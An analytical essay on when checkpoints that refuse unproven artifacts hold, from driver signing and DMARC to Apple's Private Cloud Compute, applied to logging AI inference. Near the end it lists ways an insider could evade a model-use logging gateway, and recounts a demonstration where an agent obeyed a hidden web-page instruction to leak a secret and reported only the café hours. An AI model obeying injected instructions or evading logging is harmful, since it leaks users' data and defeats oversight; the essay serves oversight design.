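PCC has also become more complicated since 2024, when a phone sent one request to one server. The 2026 contents page of Apple's security guide for PCC, copied by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' documents, lists servers that check other servers' attestations on behalf of the user's device. It also lists an "agent" that keeps some information from one request to the next, within limits. If Ben's request passes through several servers, his phone may check only the first and rely on that server's software to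 refuse any that are unlogged.

### Apple on both sides of the check

Apple writes PCC's server software, publishes the log, certifies the hardware and writes the phone software that refuses unlogged servers. By contrast, when Google's Chrome refuses an unlogged certificate, another company has usually issued it. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) concluded soon after the announcement that attestation gives users only limited guarantees, because Apple effectively owns the keys behind it.

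If Apple wanted to read requests, or was forced to, it could try several methods, some easier to detect than others. It could remove the check from people's phones with an update. Researchers could find the change by examining the update, as Dittmar's team examined earlier versions, unless Apple sent it to only a few people. Apple could also log a release that copied requests. Phones would accept it at once, while researchers might wait up to 90 days for the software image, but the log entry would remain as evidence. Finally, Apple could certify a machine that misreported its software. This would leave outsiders the least evidence, because certification happens inside Apple.

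An outside auditor, EY, examined part of that hidden process. *Apple PCC SOC 3 Report* (2026) covers Apple's controls over the system that prepares servers for PCC, from May 2025 to April 2026. The audit is useful, but Ben's phone can't check it, so Ben has to trust EY as well as Apple.

The refusal still makes it harder for Apple to change its practices quietly. Mortensen gives the example of a court order that required OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations, an obligation that ended in September 2025. An ordinary AI service can comply with such an order by keeping its records longer. If PCC works as designed, Apple would have to write new server software and put it in a public log before any phone would use it. People outside the company could then ask what had changed.

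### WhatsApp's Private Processing and Google's Private AI Compute

Meta and Google have built similar systems. In April 2025, Meta announced Private Processing, which provides AI features for WhatsApp. Mortensen calls its approach essentially identical to PCC's, but his comparison doesn't cover who keeps Meta's log or whether WhatsApp refuses a server that isn't in it.

An outside review by Trail of Bits found a weakness in how Private Processing hid its users' identities. According to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a malicious server could give each user a different key for the relay connection, then recognise the user by that key even though the relay hid their internet address. Apple's design counters this by publishing the keys in its transparency log, where anyone could notice that some users were getting different ones.

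Google's Private AI Compute does the same job for Google's own AI features. According to Google's technical description, its servers check one another's attestations before they exchange data, and a server gets its credentials only if its measurement matches Google's "internal reference values". Google therefore refuses servers itself, using values it keeps, much as a company's Kubernetes cluster refuses images under the company's own policy. The system also has a transparency log, and the security company NCC Group (2025) reviewed how the log works and how its entries match the software.

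A log helps researchers even if users' phones never check it. But it protects a user automatically only if their phone confirms that the server's software is in the log before sending anything. The evidence that devices do this is much stronger for PCC than for either of the other two systems.

### A record of software, not of use

Anyone who wants a record of how people use AI might see PCC's log as a model for one. But a new entry appears when Apple issues a release, and no entry appears when somebody sends a request. If Ben asked PCC to help him write a threatening letter, the log would be the same afterwards as before. PCC produces three main records, and only one of them concerns individual requests:

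| Record | What it lists | Who keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency log | Releases of the server software | Apple |
| Hardware ledger | Google Cloud machines in PCC | Apple |
| Apple Intelligence Report | Requests that one device has sent to PCC | The user's own device |

Users can turn on the third record in their settings and export it as a file. Ben can use it to see what his own phone has sent, or leave it off. Apple has no matching list, because PCC deletes each request after answering it and the tokens hide who sent it.

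Apple limits how much each device can use PCC. Dittmar and colleagues could make about 1,000 requests a day with one long-lived token before PCC cut them off. Sometimes PCC blocked a token for one to two months after as few as 400 consecutive requests in a day. Apple can enforce these limits by counting tokens, without learning what anyone asked. Mortensen observes that a company selling a similar service would struggle to bill customers by usage, since it would have to link each request to a named account.

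A developer could use the same technique with server software that records every request, by publishing the software's measurement and having the servers prove by attestation that they run it. The difficulty would be getting users' devices to insist on it. Ben's phone refuses unlogged servers to protect Ben, and he has no reason to bypass a check that keeps his email private. A person who wanted to hide what they were doing with a model would prefer a server without the recording software, and would choose a client program that didn't check for it. Apple's check also covers only requests that its devices send to PCC, so it wouldn't detect Apple staff running the same model on other machines.

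## What made refusal hold or fail

An iPhone can refuse an unlogged server with little disruption, because Apple supplies both the phone and the server, and the user loses only one answer. None of the other five systems has both advantages. In the table below, the Windows row describes the April 2026 policy, and the email row combines DMARC with the large providers' bulk-sender rules.

| System | Relying party | Checkpoint | Object checked | Who pays for a wrongful refusal | Exceptions | Override | Revocation |
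|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows drivers | The user's computer | Loading the driver | The driver's signature | The computer's owner | Drivers on Microsoft's allow list; machines still in evaluation mode | Not for a single driver; the owner can turn off the whole policy | A blocklist inside Windows; the kernel ignores certificate revocation lists |
| Apple notarization | The user's Mac | First opening | The developer's signature and Apple's ticket | The developer and the user | Software without the quarantine attribute | Yes, through System Settings | Online checks and revocation tickets |
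| Kubernetes with Sigstore | The organisation's cluster | Creating a pod | The signature on one image digest | The organisation | Unchecked namespaces and exempted images | Administrators can change the policy | Stops new pods but not running ones |
| DMARC and bulk-sender rules | The recipient's mail provider | Delivery | Whether an authenticated domain matches the From line | Senders, recipients and mailing lists | Some forwarded mail and small senders | Users can approve a domain, within limits | The domain's owner changes its DNS records |
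| Go checksum database | The developer's computer | First download of a version | The module's hash, compared with the log | The developer | Private modules | One setting turns the check off | None in the log; the mirror can drop a module |
| Private Cloud Compute | The user's device | Before sending a request | The server's software and hardware | The user and Apple | None that Apple describes | None that Apple describes | Apple can stop offering a server |

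Of the systems compared here, container admission is the only one where a single organisation, the one running the Kubernetes cluster, writes the rule, runs the check and suffers nearly all the consequences of mistakes. Much of the harm from a mail provider's mistakes falls on other people, so the provider can refuse more mail than they would like.

### Why relying parties accept what lacks proof

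A relying party usually has to decide whether to refuse unproven items while many honest suppliers still provide no proof. Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*, describe the resulting problem. If every honest sender authenticated its messages, a receiver could treat any unauthenticated message as a forgery. But while some honest senders don't, the receiver can't tell whether an unauthenticated message is honest or forged. Accepting such messages gives up the main benefit of authentication, but refusing them cuts the receiver off from every honest sender who hasn't adopted it.

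They describe a tipping point, which can be written as

B(x) > c + d(x)

Here x is the share of users who have adopted the technology, and B(x) is the benefit to a user of adopting it and refusing unproven messages. The ordinary burden of adopting it is c, and d(x) is the harm from losing contact with everyone who has not adopted it. When x is small, B(x) is small and d(x) is large, so nobody refuses unproven messages. Senders then have little reason to adopt the technology, and x stays small.

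A receiver can avoid this problem if it knows which senders have adopted authentication. Programs for SSH, a protocol for controlling remote machines, record which servers have authenticated themselves before and expect them to do so again. Ozment and Schechter also suggest that a domain could publish a signed statement that it authenticates its messages. Receivers could then refuse unauthenticated messages in that domain's name and still accept them from other domains. A DMARC policy does a similar job for email.

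Another solution is to require adoption. Ozment and Schechter thought that nobody could do this for the whole internet, but that governments and industries could do it for some users. This may not be enough to reach the tipping point. Card companies made online merchants adopt HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic, yet in 2006 there were fewer than 300,000 certificates for such sites, compared with 40 million domain names under .com alone. Chrome later came close to imposing a universal requirement for certificate logging, because few certificate authorities could accept having Chrome reject their certificates.

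Adoption can also begin inside one organisation, which gets most of the benefit without waiting for anybody else. SSH spread this way, and a company can start the same way by signing its own container images. With the Go checksum database, module authors don't have to adopt anything, because the database supplies the proof for them.

### A worked example

Suppose a mail provider receives a million legitimate messages a day, along with 500 forgeries that its check would catch. Refusing a legitimate message costs the people involved $2 on average. Delivering a forgery does $20 of harm on average, because most recipients ignore it and a few lose a lot of money. These figures are invented, but the method works with any others. Refusing is worthwhile if

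forgeries × harm from each > legitimate messages × share that fails × cost of each refusal

The left side is 500 × $20, or $10,000 a day. The provider breaks even when 0.5% of legitimate mail fails the check, since 1,000,000 × 0.005 × $2 is also $10,000.

The provider starts in audit mode and finds that 5% of legitimate mail fails. Working this out takes some effort, because the 500 forgeries are not marked among the 50,500 failures in the log. The provider tells the honest senders what to fix and announces that in 90 days it will start refusing mail that fails.

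| Day | Legitimate mail that fails | Daily cost of refusing it | Daily harm avoided by refusing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | $100,000 | $10,000 | Accept |
| 60 | 1% | $20,000 | $10,000 | Accept |
| 90 | 0.3% | $6,000 | $10,000 | Refuse |

The forgeries do $900,000 of harm during the 90 days of audit mode. Refusing mail from the first day would prevent that harm, but the wrongful refusals would cost $9 million if 5% of legitimate mail kept failing authentication.

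The deadline matters as much as the audit. Senders lose nothing while the provider still accepts their mail, so without a date the share that fails might have stayed at 5%. Thaler (2017) is more sceptical about dates. In *Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions*, written for the Internet Architecture Board, which advises on the internet's technical development, he warns that nobody can impose a timetable on uncoordinated changes across the internet. He says criteria for moving to the next phase, such as use of the old system falling below a certain level, are more often useful.

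The Windows driver policy uses such criteria for each machine. They protect owners of old hardware but put little pressure on anyone to replace it. The mail provider could combine the two approaches by setting a date and postponing it only if more than 0.5% of legitimate mail still fails. But senders who expect a postponement would have less reason to hurry.

The provider could also begin with the senders who are ready. Suppose large companies send 800,000 of the million legitimate messages, only 0.2% of theirs fail, compared with 5% overall, and 300 of the 500 forgeries use their names. Refusing unproven mail in these companies' names would cost $3,200 a day and prevent $6,000 of harm, so the provider could start immediately. For everyone else, refusing would cost $96,800 a day and prevent only $4,000 of harm.

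The calculation so far counts everybody's costs. Suppose instead that the provider counts only a tenth of the cost of wrongful refusals, because senders and recipients bear the rest, but all the harm from forgeries, because users blame it for them. It would then break even at 5% and might refuse from the first day, although everyone together would lose $90,000 a day. An organisation that bears all the losses from its own mistakes is instead tempted to refuse too little, since an outage may worry it more than an attack that might never happen.

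### Eight conditions

The six systems suggest eight conditions for a refusal to work:

1. The artifact cannot take effect without passing the checkpoint.
2. Whoever controls the checkpoint gains from refusing and doesn't supply the artifact.
3. There is a fixed object to check.
4. Honest suppliers can comply cheaply before enforcement begins.
5. Suppliers cannot easily go elsewhere.
6. Exceptions and overrides shrink with time.
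7. Revocation reaches the checkpoint.
8. The check tests the property that matters.

### The checkpoint and its owner

Private Cloud Compute's check can't be avoided, because a server that a phone refuses can't decrypt the request. Gatekeeper is much easier to avoid, for example with a command pasted into Terminal. Windows is in between, because a signed driver can load code that Windows never checks. To prevent that, the relying party would also have to control what an approved artifact does after it starts.

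Gmail is an example of a relying party with a reason to refuse someone else's artifact. It wants to keep forgeries from its users, and other organisations send most of the mail it checks. Browser makers are in a similar position on the web. *SoK* (2023), a survey of transparency logs, points out that only browser makers can block a dishonest certificate authority, which concentrates power in a few companies.

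Microsoft's incentives are less clear-cut, even though other companies write most of the drivers it refuses. It gains from blocking a dangerous driver but loses if customers blame Windows for a broken printer. Microsoft says on its page about recommended driver block rules that blocking a driver can stop a device from working or, rarely, crash the computer. It therefore often leaves some known vulnerable drivers off the blocklist built into Windows while manufacturers move their customers to fixed versions. The list it publishes for administrators is usually more complete.

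In Private Cloud Compute and in a company's own Kubernetes cluster, one organisation controls both the software and the check, so the refusal restrains intruders much better than it restrains the organisation itself. Whether the check needs an independent controller depends on whom it is meant to restrain.

The Go database checks the most clearly defined object, because a module version is a fixed set of files with one correct hash. Email is harder to check because mailing lists have legitimate reasons to alter messages. Even a check on a fixed object can miss something important, as Apple's did when files outside the measured software could change how a server behaved.

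### What suppliers can do

Compliance is easiest when suppliers don't have to do anything, as with Go modules, or when a few companies can do the work for everyone else. Certificate logging benefited from such companies even before Chrome's general rule. In early 2018, Stark and colleagues found that 42.4% of the compliant sites among the 10,000 most popular used certificates obtained by Cloudflare, a company that delivers websites for their owners. Cloudflare logged those certificates even though no browser required it for most of the sites.

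Thaler writes that change is easiest when the benefits go to those who bear the burden. Yahoo's 2014 email policy survived even though much of its burden fell on mailing list operators rather than on those who benefited. A heavy compliance burden makes a refusal less fair and less beneficial overall, but it doesn't force a relying party to back down if others bear it.

A shop that sends newsletters can't replace its Gmail readers with readers at a more lenient provider, so it has to follow Gmail's rules. A company that supplies unsigned container images is under much less pressure to sign them, because many of its customers don't check signatures. A customer that does check signatures but needs the image may have to exempt it, unless it reviews the image and approves the digest itself.

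The people a relying party protects can also switch to one that doesn't refuse. Stark and colleagues read 75 help-forum threads about Chrome's certificate-logging errors, and in 19% of them users noted that the site worked in another browser. One user had downloaded a second browser and was starting to like it. A browser that enforces a rule before its competitors do therefore risks losing users, and a victim who switches during a real attack loses the protection.

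Thaler's remedy is for an outside organisation to get competitors to change at about the same time. He credits the Internet Society, a non-profit, with doing this for World IPv6 Launch, a coordinated start for a newer version of the internet's basic protocol. Google announced its bulk-sender rules with Yahoo's support, which probably helped in the same way by leaving senders with fewer lenient providers.

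### Exceptions and revocation

Chrome's early rule for extended validation certificates exempted a list of older certificates that were already in public logs but didn't carry receipts. The list's share of connections using extended validation certificates fell as intended, from more than 70% at first to about 7% a year later, and Google removed the list in June 2017. The Windows exception for drivers signed with old certificates lasted much longer, and attackers could use it for new drivers by falsifying dates.

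Part of the difference is that Chrome listed particular certificates, while Windows accepted anything that appeared to meet a description. An attacker can't add an artifact to a closed list, but can often make one fit a description. The allow list in the new driver policy is closer to Chrome's approach, although Microsoft says it includes publishers as well as individual drivers, so a publisher's entry might cover a driver Microsoft has never seen.

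Go's exemption for private modules has no end date and doesn't need one, unless a developer sets the exemption too broadly. An exception matters mainly if an attacker can use it. Thaler similarly points out that running an old and a new protocol side by side lets attackers choose the weaker one.

Apple's revocation tickets reach the Mac that decides whether to run the software. Microsoft has had trouble for years getting driver blocklist updates to Windows PCs. The Stack's *Windows fails to update vulnerable driver blocklist for three years* reports that the researcher Will Dormann found a fully updated Windows 10 machine using a blocklist from December 2019. Microsoft had updated its published list, but Windows never downloaded the new version automatically.

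The blocklist has been on by default since the 2022 update to Windows 11, and Microsoft now offers the newest version as an optional update. A device's owner can turn the list off, but Windows still enforces it if memory integrity, a separate kernel protection, is active. *Windows memory integrity switches on automatically for eligible devices in October 2026* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Microsoft is turning this protection on by default on more machines. That should make the blocklist harder to avoid, but the blocklist can't stop a driver that Microsoft has left off it. If a listed driver is already running, it continues until the machine restarts, much as a Kubernetes pod keeps running after its signer loses trust.

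### Avoiding a check and passing it

Attackers can avoid the check, for example by getting users to paste commands into Terminal or by deploying images in Kubernetes namespaces that aren't checked. They can also send something harmful that passes the check, such as notarized malware or mail from a lookalike domain.

The relying party can stop attackers from avoiding a check by moving the checkpoint or closing an exception. Neither helps if harmful artifacts pass the check. The relying party then needs a better test, or a quick way to revoke approval once somebody discovers the harm.

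Go's check worked as designed on the malicious BoltDB imitation, but developers needed a different test to tell whether the code was safe. DMARC doesn't test whether the sender is honest, so the recipient of a fake invoice also needs another test.

Some attacks both pass the signature check and avoid it. For example, a signed Windows loader passes the check, then fetches unsigned code that avoids it. Published counts can also mix the two methods. In their study of kernel attacks, Magdy and Zohdy include flawed drivers in the group that bypassed signing, although these drivers have valid signatures and pass the check.

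Closing one route can push attackers to another. Suppose that once the mail provider starts refusing, 400 of the 500 daily forgers move to lookalike domains and do just as much harm. Refusal now prevents only $2,000 of harm a day instead of $10,000, while wrongful refusals still cost $6,000, so it is no longer worthwhile. To detect this, the provider would have to measure fraud among the messages it accepts, because its count of refused messages would fall just as much if the 400 forgers had given up.

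### Which conditions look necessary

An unavoidable checkpoint is the strongest candidate for a necessary condition for refusal to hold, at least against attackers who know how to bypass a partial one. A partial checkpoint can still stop careless attackers and make attacks harder for the rest, as driver signing seems to have done. Someone must also have a lasting reason to refuse. That party needs to be independent of the supplier only if the check is meant to restrain the supplier.

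Any check that compares hashes or signatures needs a fixed object. Mail providers can partly do without one by judging a sender's history and the content of the message, but those judgements can be wrong. A refusal must test the right property to prevent a particular harm, but one that doesn't can still last for years because it works against some other problem.

The remaining conditions seem to help, and some matter only in certain designs. Yahoo's policy lasted even though complying took mailing lists a lot of work. If suppliers have no reason to sign their images, an organisation can still check them if it is willing to approve them itself. An exception can remain forever if attackers can't use it. Go's log prevents someone from secretly giving one developer different code even though it has no revocation. But revocation is essential when a check often passes things that later prove harmful,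 as driver signing and notarization do.

Six cases can't establish much more than this. One system that works without a condition is evidence that the condition isn't always necessary, but finding more working systems that meet a condition can't prove it necessary. All six were chosen because they refuse something and are still in use, which leaves out projects that tried to refuse and gave up. The conditions also come from the same cases used to test them, and the cases aren't independent, since Apple built two of them and Google has a large part in several.

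The cases also cannot separate the effects of eight conditions, particularly when companies introduced several protections at once. The known failures are a skewed sample too, because they include only the harmful artifacts that somebody caught. A better test would use the conditions to predict, before a new refusal begins, how it will fare. The Windows driver policy could be tested this way if Microsoft publishes how many machines reach enforcement and how attackers get into the kernel on those that do.

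## Which conditions AI inference could meet

A rule against unlogged AI could refuse model software or weights that are missing from a public log, or it could refuse any use of a model that nobody recorded. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Developers store them in files, so they can hash, sign and log them as Ana did with her photo-renaming program. A use is an event, so after Ben types a question and the model produces an answer, an inspector can examine only any records somebody kept.

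### Why copied text proves so little

An AI's answer looks like an artifact, so Ben's employer might try to accept AI-written reports only with proof that the AI use was logged. *AEX* (2026) proposes that existing AI services supply part of that proof by signing a statement that ties a specific request to its response. If Ben passes on the statement with the unaltered text, his employer can check it. But Ben can leave out the statement, or reword a sentence so that the text no longer matches.

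His employer can't treat a missing statement as a sign of hidden AI use, because reports that people write themselves don't have one either. Ozment and Schechter described a similar problem, but theirs goes away once every honest sender has adopted authentication. Here, human writing would still arrive unsigned even if every AI service signed every answer. The services are also far from doing that. Sharif, in a draft proposal for an internet standard, writes that no production system signs each output in a way that ties it to a model version and its training data.

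The server therefore has to refuse before it releases the answer. It can record the request and the answer in a log, wait for confirmation, and then release the answer. This works if the server's software always follows these steps and nobody can run the model on other software. Approved servers can then prevent unlogged use by refusing to run unapproved files, as long as no usable copy of the weights exists elsewhere.

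### Signing a model's weights

Tools for signing model weights already exist. In *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) announced the first full version of a signing tool from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. A specification, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), was public by June. OpenSSF (2025) credits contributors from Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta and several other companies.

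A large model may consist of many files, so the tool hashes each one and lists the hashes and file locations in a manifest, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains. The publisher signs the manifest. The tool accepts ordinary keys, but Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends the short-lived certificates and public log that Sigstore uses for container images.

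NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. That September, the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, approved guidance on signing, *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025). Sigstore's signing software was still labelled "alpha" in its release of 10 October 2025 (*model-signing 1.1.1* (2025)). As with container images, this evidence concerns publishers and doesn't show how many users check a signature before they load a model.

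A Kubernetes cluster could make that check compulsory. An ordinary admission controller checks the image of the server program, but the weights often sit in separate storage because they are so large. The company could cover them too:

1. Its policy names the publisher it trusts or, more strictly, the hash of one exact manifest.
2. The admission controller admits a model server only if its image includes a verification program.
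3. Before the server starts, that program checks the manifest's signature and log entry, hashes the weight files and compares the results with the manifest.
4. If everything matches, the server loads those files from storage that nobody can alter in the meantime. Otherwise it stops before answering any request.

The check takes time but is practical. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up a terabyte. Hashing it at two gigabytes a second takes 500 seconds, or a little over eight minutes, and several processors can share the work.

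Google (2025) points out that a signature's guarantee holds only if nobody has compromised the systems that trained the model. A company that retrains or compresses a downloaded model creates new files that don't match the publisher's manifest, so it has to sign them itself.

### Three people who might want to avoid a log

How far a rule against unlogged use could work depends on who runs the model. Ben uses a hosted model, which runs on its developer's servers. Ana's company uses its own machines to run an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download for free. Carla works for an AI developer, where she administers the cluster that runs an unreleased model.

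| Condition | Ben: hosted model | Ana's company: downloaded weights | Carla: internal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Unavoidable checkpoint | Yes | No | Only if staff can't get usable weights |
| 2. Gatekeeper with a reason to refuse, separate from the supplier | Mostly | No | No, unless an outsider holds some control |
| 3. Fixed object | Yes, a record of each answer | Yes for the weights, until someone alters them | Yes, but it changes often |
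| 4. Cheap compliance | Yes | Yes for signing; little reason to log | Yes for ordinary requests, no for much research |
| 5. Nowhere else to go | Partly | No | Yes, for a few months |
| 6. Shrinking exceptions | Possible | No | Difficult |
| 7. Revocation reaches the checkpoint | Yes | No | Only through the official servers |
| 8. Tests the right property | No, it only records | No | No, it only records |

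Carla's case deserves the most attention because she has the most capable model and the fewest outsiders can see what she does with it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic used its Mythos Preview model internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. Staff may also have "helpful-only" versions, which lack the safety filters of public models. Anthropic conceded in February 2026 that its security standard at the time did not cover sophisticated insiders.

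### The way past the checkpoint

Ben has to use his provider's servers because the model's weights never leave them, so if the provider releases only logged answers, he can't get unlogged ones. The provider has a reason to require logging, since it wants to find customers who misuse its model, but it risks losing customers who dislike being recorded.

Most current work on verifying AI services checks the provider instead. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) lists ways a provider could save money unnoticed, such as substituting a smaller model or cutting its reasoning short, and proposes a proof customers could check on an ordinary computer. Under *IMMACULATE* (2026), the provider publishes a hash of its model and faces random audits. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a service in Microsoft's cloud with a public policy that specifies the approved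 versions of the model, software and standing instructions. These methods could let Ben refuse a dishonest provider, but they don't expose a use that the provider wants to hide. The proof in *FlashProve-Next* shows that the provider holds a valid computation for one answer, but the provider could run the same model elsewhere without producing a proof.

Ana's company fails the first condition because it controls the machines, the software and the weights, so it can install a log and later remove it. Developers of proprietary models have a partial remedy. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes hardware that unlocks a model only after remote attestation succeeds, so a developer could supply encrypted weights that can be decrypted only on servers with logging software. This can't work for open weights, because the company can download an unencrypted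 copy.

Suppose Carla's employer makes staff use a gateway that logs each person's name, request and answer. Its admission controller refuses any model server that lacks the gateway. An ordinary researcher can't easily get round this, but Carla has several ways:

- She can approve a server image with no logging, if she can use the company's signing identity.
- She can exempt a namespace, or start the server directly on a node.
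- She can copy the weights to a machine outside the cluster.
- She can use the gateway and delete the entry afterwards, if she also administers the log.

Carla's employer would like to catch a thief, so it has some reason to refuse inference it cannot verify. But it also built the model, signs the software and runs the check, and the person hiding a use of the model might be Carla's manager. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that secret internal use of very advanced AI could concentrate power enough to enable a coup. It recommends internal policies on who may use the most capable systems and under what conditions. If the company's leaders write and enforce those policies alone, they can exempt themselves.

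### What logging before release would cost

For hosted and internal models, the fixed object would be a record of the request and answer, which the server can complete before it releases anything. Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, built a system that works in this order. Their system, CORDE, runs an AI agent in hardware that hides its memory from the provider, and keeps a log on separate machines with the same protection. It records the moments when a user's data leaves the protected server, for example because the agent searches the web:

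1. The agent's software sends the log the exact data, the recipient and the reason.
2. The log stores the entry permanently and confirms it.
3. The software sends the data only after it receives the confirmation. If the log is down, the data stays where it is.

Each user's entries carry consecutive numbers, and the log signs the latest number, so a user who retrieves all the entries can see whether one is missing. A provider might still write to one log and show users another. To prevent this, each log has its own key, and the AI server identifies the log it writes to before users send the server anything.

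Logging added little delay. Over 723 test tasks, the average time rose 0.44%, from 153.66 to 154.34 seconds. Each log entry took about 43 milliseconds, while the model took minutes. Storage needn't be a problem either. *IMMACULATE* keeps more technical detail than a plain log would and needs about a kilobyte for each token, the short piece of text a model produces at each step, so a billion tokens would fill about a terabyte. The provider can delete the data after a set period if no customer asks for an audit.

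CORDE's design could record every answer Carla receives, but it relies on motives she may not share. CORDE's users read the log to catch a cheating provider, but here the user is the suspect, so somebody else has to read it. Shiina and colleagues also assume that a provider will avoid any cheating its users could detect, because it would lose their trust. Being detected a week later may not deter an employee who plans to leave the country with a stolen cyberweapon.

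Most of Carla's colleagues would not have to do anything, because the gateway would log their requests, much as the Go database logs modules without their authors' help. Research is harder to accommodate. People who study or improve a model alter its weights, examine its inner workings and rewrite the software that runs it, sometimes many times a day. Each change produces a new hash that someone must approve. Ana's company could sign its weights just as easily, but it gains little from sending an outsider a log of what it does with them.

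### Three months behind

Ben could switch to an open-weight model and keep no log. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag this would mean by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's benchmark score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

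Ben would therefore give up about three months of progress, which many people would hardly notice. The gap between open and hosted models depends on the task and the measure. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average since January 2026 at four months. For cybersecurity, its researcher Alexander Barry finds a gap of six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). A log of hosted use could give defenders that long to fix the flaws a new model can find before attackers can look for them unrecorded. After that, the log no longer restrains anyone who can run an equally capable open model.

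Ben may not even need an open model, because closed providers keep different records. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic requires business customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days, while OpenAI was testing a way to look for misuse without keeping customers' data. A law could bind all the closed providers, but open weights would remain available. The American government recently debated banning them and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

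Ana's company has already gone elsewhere. Carla has the least choice of the three, because Raschka compares only public models and hers is ahead of those. If her employer is six weeks ahead of its own public release, and open models take another 93 days to catch up, switching to an open model would put her about 135 days behind. This estimate is rough, since the two leads may not be measured on the same abilities. But it suggests that someone in her position who wants the newest abilities would try to get past the log before settling for an open model.

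### Exceptions, revocation and purpose

A provider can end a customer's exemption from logging when the contract expires, but every open-weight model already on the internet is in effect a permanent legacy exception, because its publisher can't recall the copies.

Exceptions would probably multiply inside an AI developer. Training keeps producing new versions of a model, safety testers need helpful-only ones, and engineers need direct access during an emergency. An exception limited to one model and one team can expire automatically if it has an end date, but an exemption for "research" would soon cover most of the company. Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers report how many people can use versions with reduced safety filters. A regulator that received this number regularly could see whether at least that exception was shrinking.

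Revocation works well in Ben's case, because his next request fails once the provider closes his account. If a publisher withdraws its signature from a faulty model, Ana's company can ignore the withdrawal, and a server that has already loaded the weights keeps running. Carla's employer can block her account at the gateway, but the block doesn't affect weights she has copied.

Even a complete log wouldn't test whether a use is harmful. Carla could ask for help with a real attack and describe it as a security exercise, and the server would record her request and answer it. In a demonstration, Shiina and colleagues gave their agent a secret, told it not to share it, and then asked it for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained a hidden instruction to send the secret to another address. The agent obeyed, and told the user only the opening hours. The log recorded the leak exactly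 but didn't prevent it. A person or a program has to read such entries to detect harm, and has to read them before the server sends the answer if the aim is to prevent it.

### Giving an outsider the key

The developer could reduce Carla's power by giving some control to a separate organisation, the custodian. In the weaker version, the custodian signs the list of approved software that each node checks, as a second organisation could in the C8s design for Kubernetes. Carla then can't approve a server without logging, but she can still copy the weights to a machine without that check.

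In the stronger version, the custodian also holds the key that decrypts the weights:

1. The developer encrypts the weights as soon as training ends, and gives the key to the custodian.
2. A server starts the approved logging software and sends the custodian a remote attestation.
3. The custodian checks that the hardware is genuine, that the software is on the approved list, and that the server writes to the right log.
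4. It sends the key, encrypted so that only this server can read it.
5. The server decrypts the weights in protected memory and logs each answer before releasing it.

CORDE already handles stored conversations this way. Its log service holds the key to those conversations and gives it only to servers that run the expected software and write to that log.

| What Carla tries | Developer controls everything | Custodian signs the software list | Custodian also holds the key |
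|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a server without logging in the cluster | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Running copied weights on another machine | Works | Works | Fails, because the copy is encrypted |
| Running a copy made before encryption | Works | Works | Works |
| Sending a harmful request under a false description | Works, but leaves a record | Works, but leaves a record | Works, but leaves a record |

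The third row is the hardest to fix. The custodian can't withhold a key for a model it doesn't know about, and training produces many intermediate versions that are nearly as capable as the final one. To cover those, the training machines would also have to run approved software that encrypts every version before saving it. This kind of hardware is still vulnerable to physical attacks, and the developer may own the building and the machines, so the custodian would need some control over who can open a server.

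No developer is known to have given an outsider such a key. The nearest thing may be the assessors from four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, that OpenAI admitted in November 2026. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes their task as evaluating the alignment of its models, its safeguards and its monitoring systems, not deciding whether a server may start. The law doesn't require a custodian either. Delaney and colleagues explain that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to describe how they manage the risks of internal use, but set no minimum standard for the plan. They suggest that developers tell regulators, in confidence, whether they log all internal use and whether sensitive operations need more than one person's approval, though the regulator would still be relying on the developer's word.

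### Privacy, outages and the power to refuse

A log of everything people ask an AI is dangerous to keep. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, reports that leaks from several AI companies have exposed hundreds of thousands of confidential chats. Carla's colleagues have less claim to privacy when they use their employer's model at work, but one of them might ask it how to report the company's misconduct, and managers shouldn't be able to look that up.

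The log could store only hashes, which would let an auditor confirm that a record produced later was genuine, but not search for misuse. OpenAI's approach for its customers is Private Safety Processing, in which software looks for patterns of misuse and sends the company a narrow warning without the text. Tetali, an OpenAI employee, argues in the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy* that such technology can improve both privacy and safety. Shiina and colleagues caution that nobody has settled how much a long series of warnings might reveal. In late November, OpenAI went further towards privacy and began testing a service on hardware meant to stop even its own engineers from reading requests (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*). For internal use, the developer could encrypt the full log so that opening an entry requires both its own approval and the custodian's.

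Refusing to run a model when the log or the custodian is down could stop a company's work. One remedy is to lend each server the key for a limited time. If a loan lasts 24 hours and servers renew it every 12, every running server has at least 12 hours left when an outage begins. An outage shorter than 12 hours therefore stops none of them, although a server that crashes during the outage can't restart until it ends. The drawback is that a server the custodian no longer trusts can keep running for up to 24 hours. Longer loans would keep servers running through longer outages but would also delay revocation further.

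A lost log is harder to recover from. CORDE keeps copies of the log's state on several machines, but if too many fail at once, the old log can't resume and users can no longer retrieve verified records from it. A developer who wanted to hide records could cause such a failure deliberately and call it an accident.

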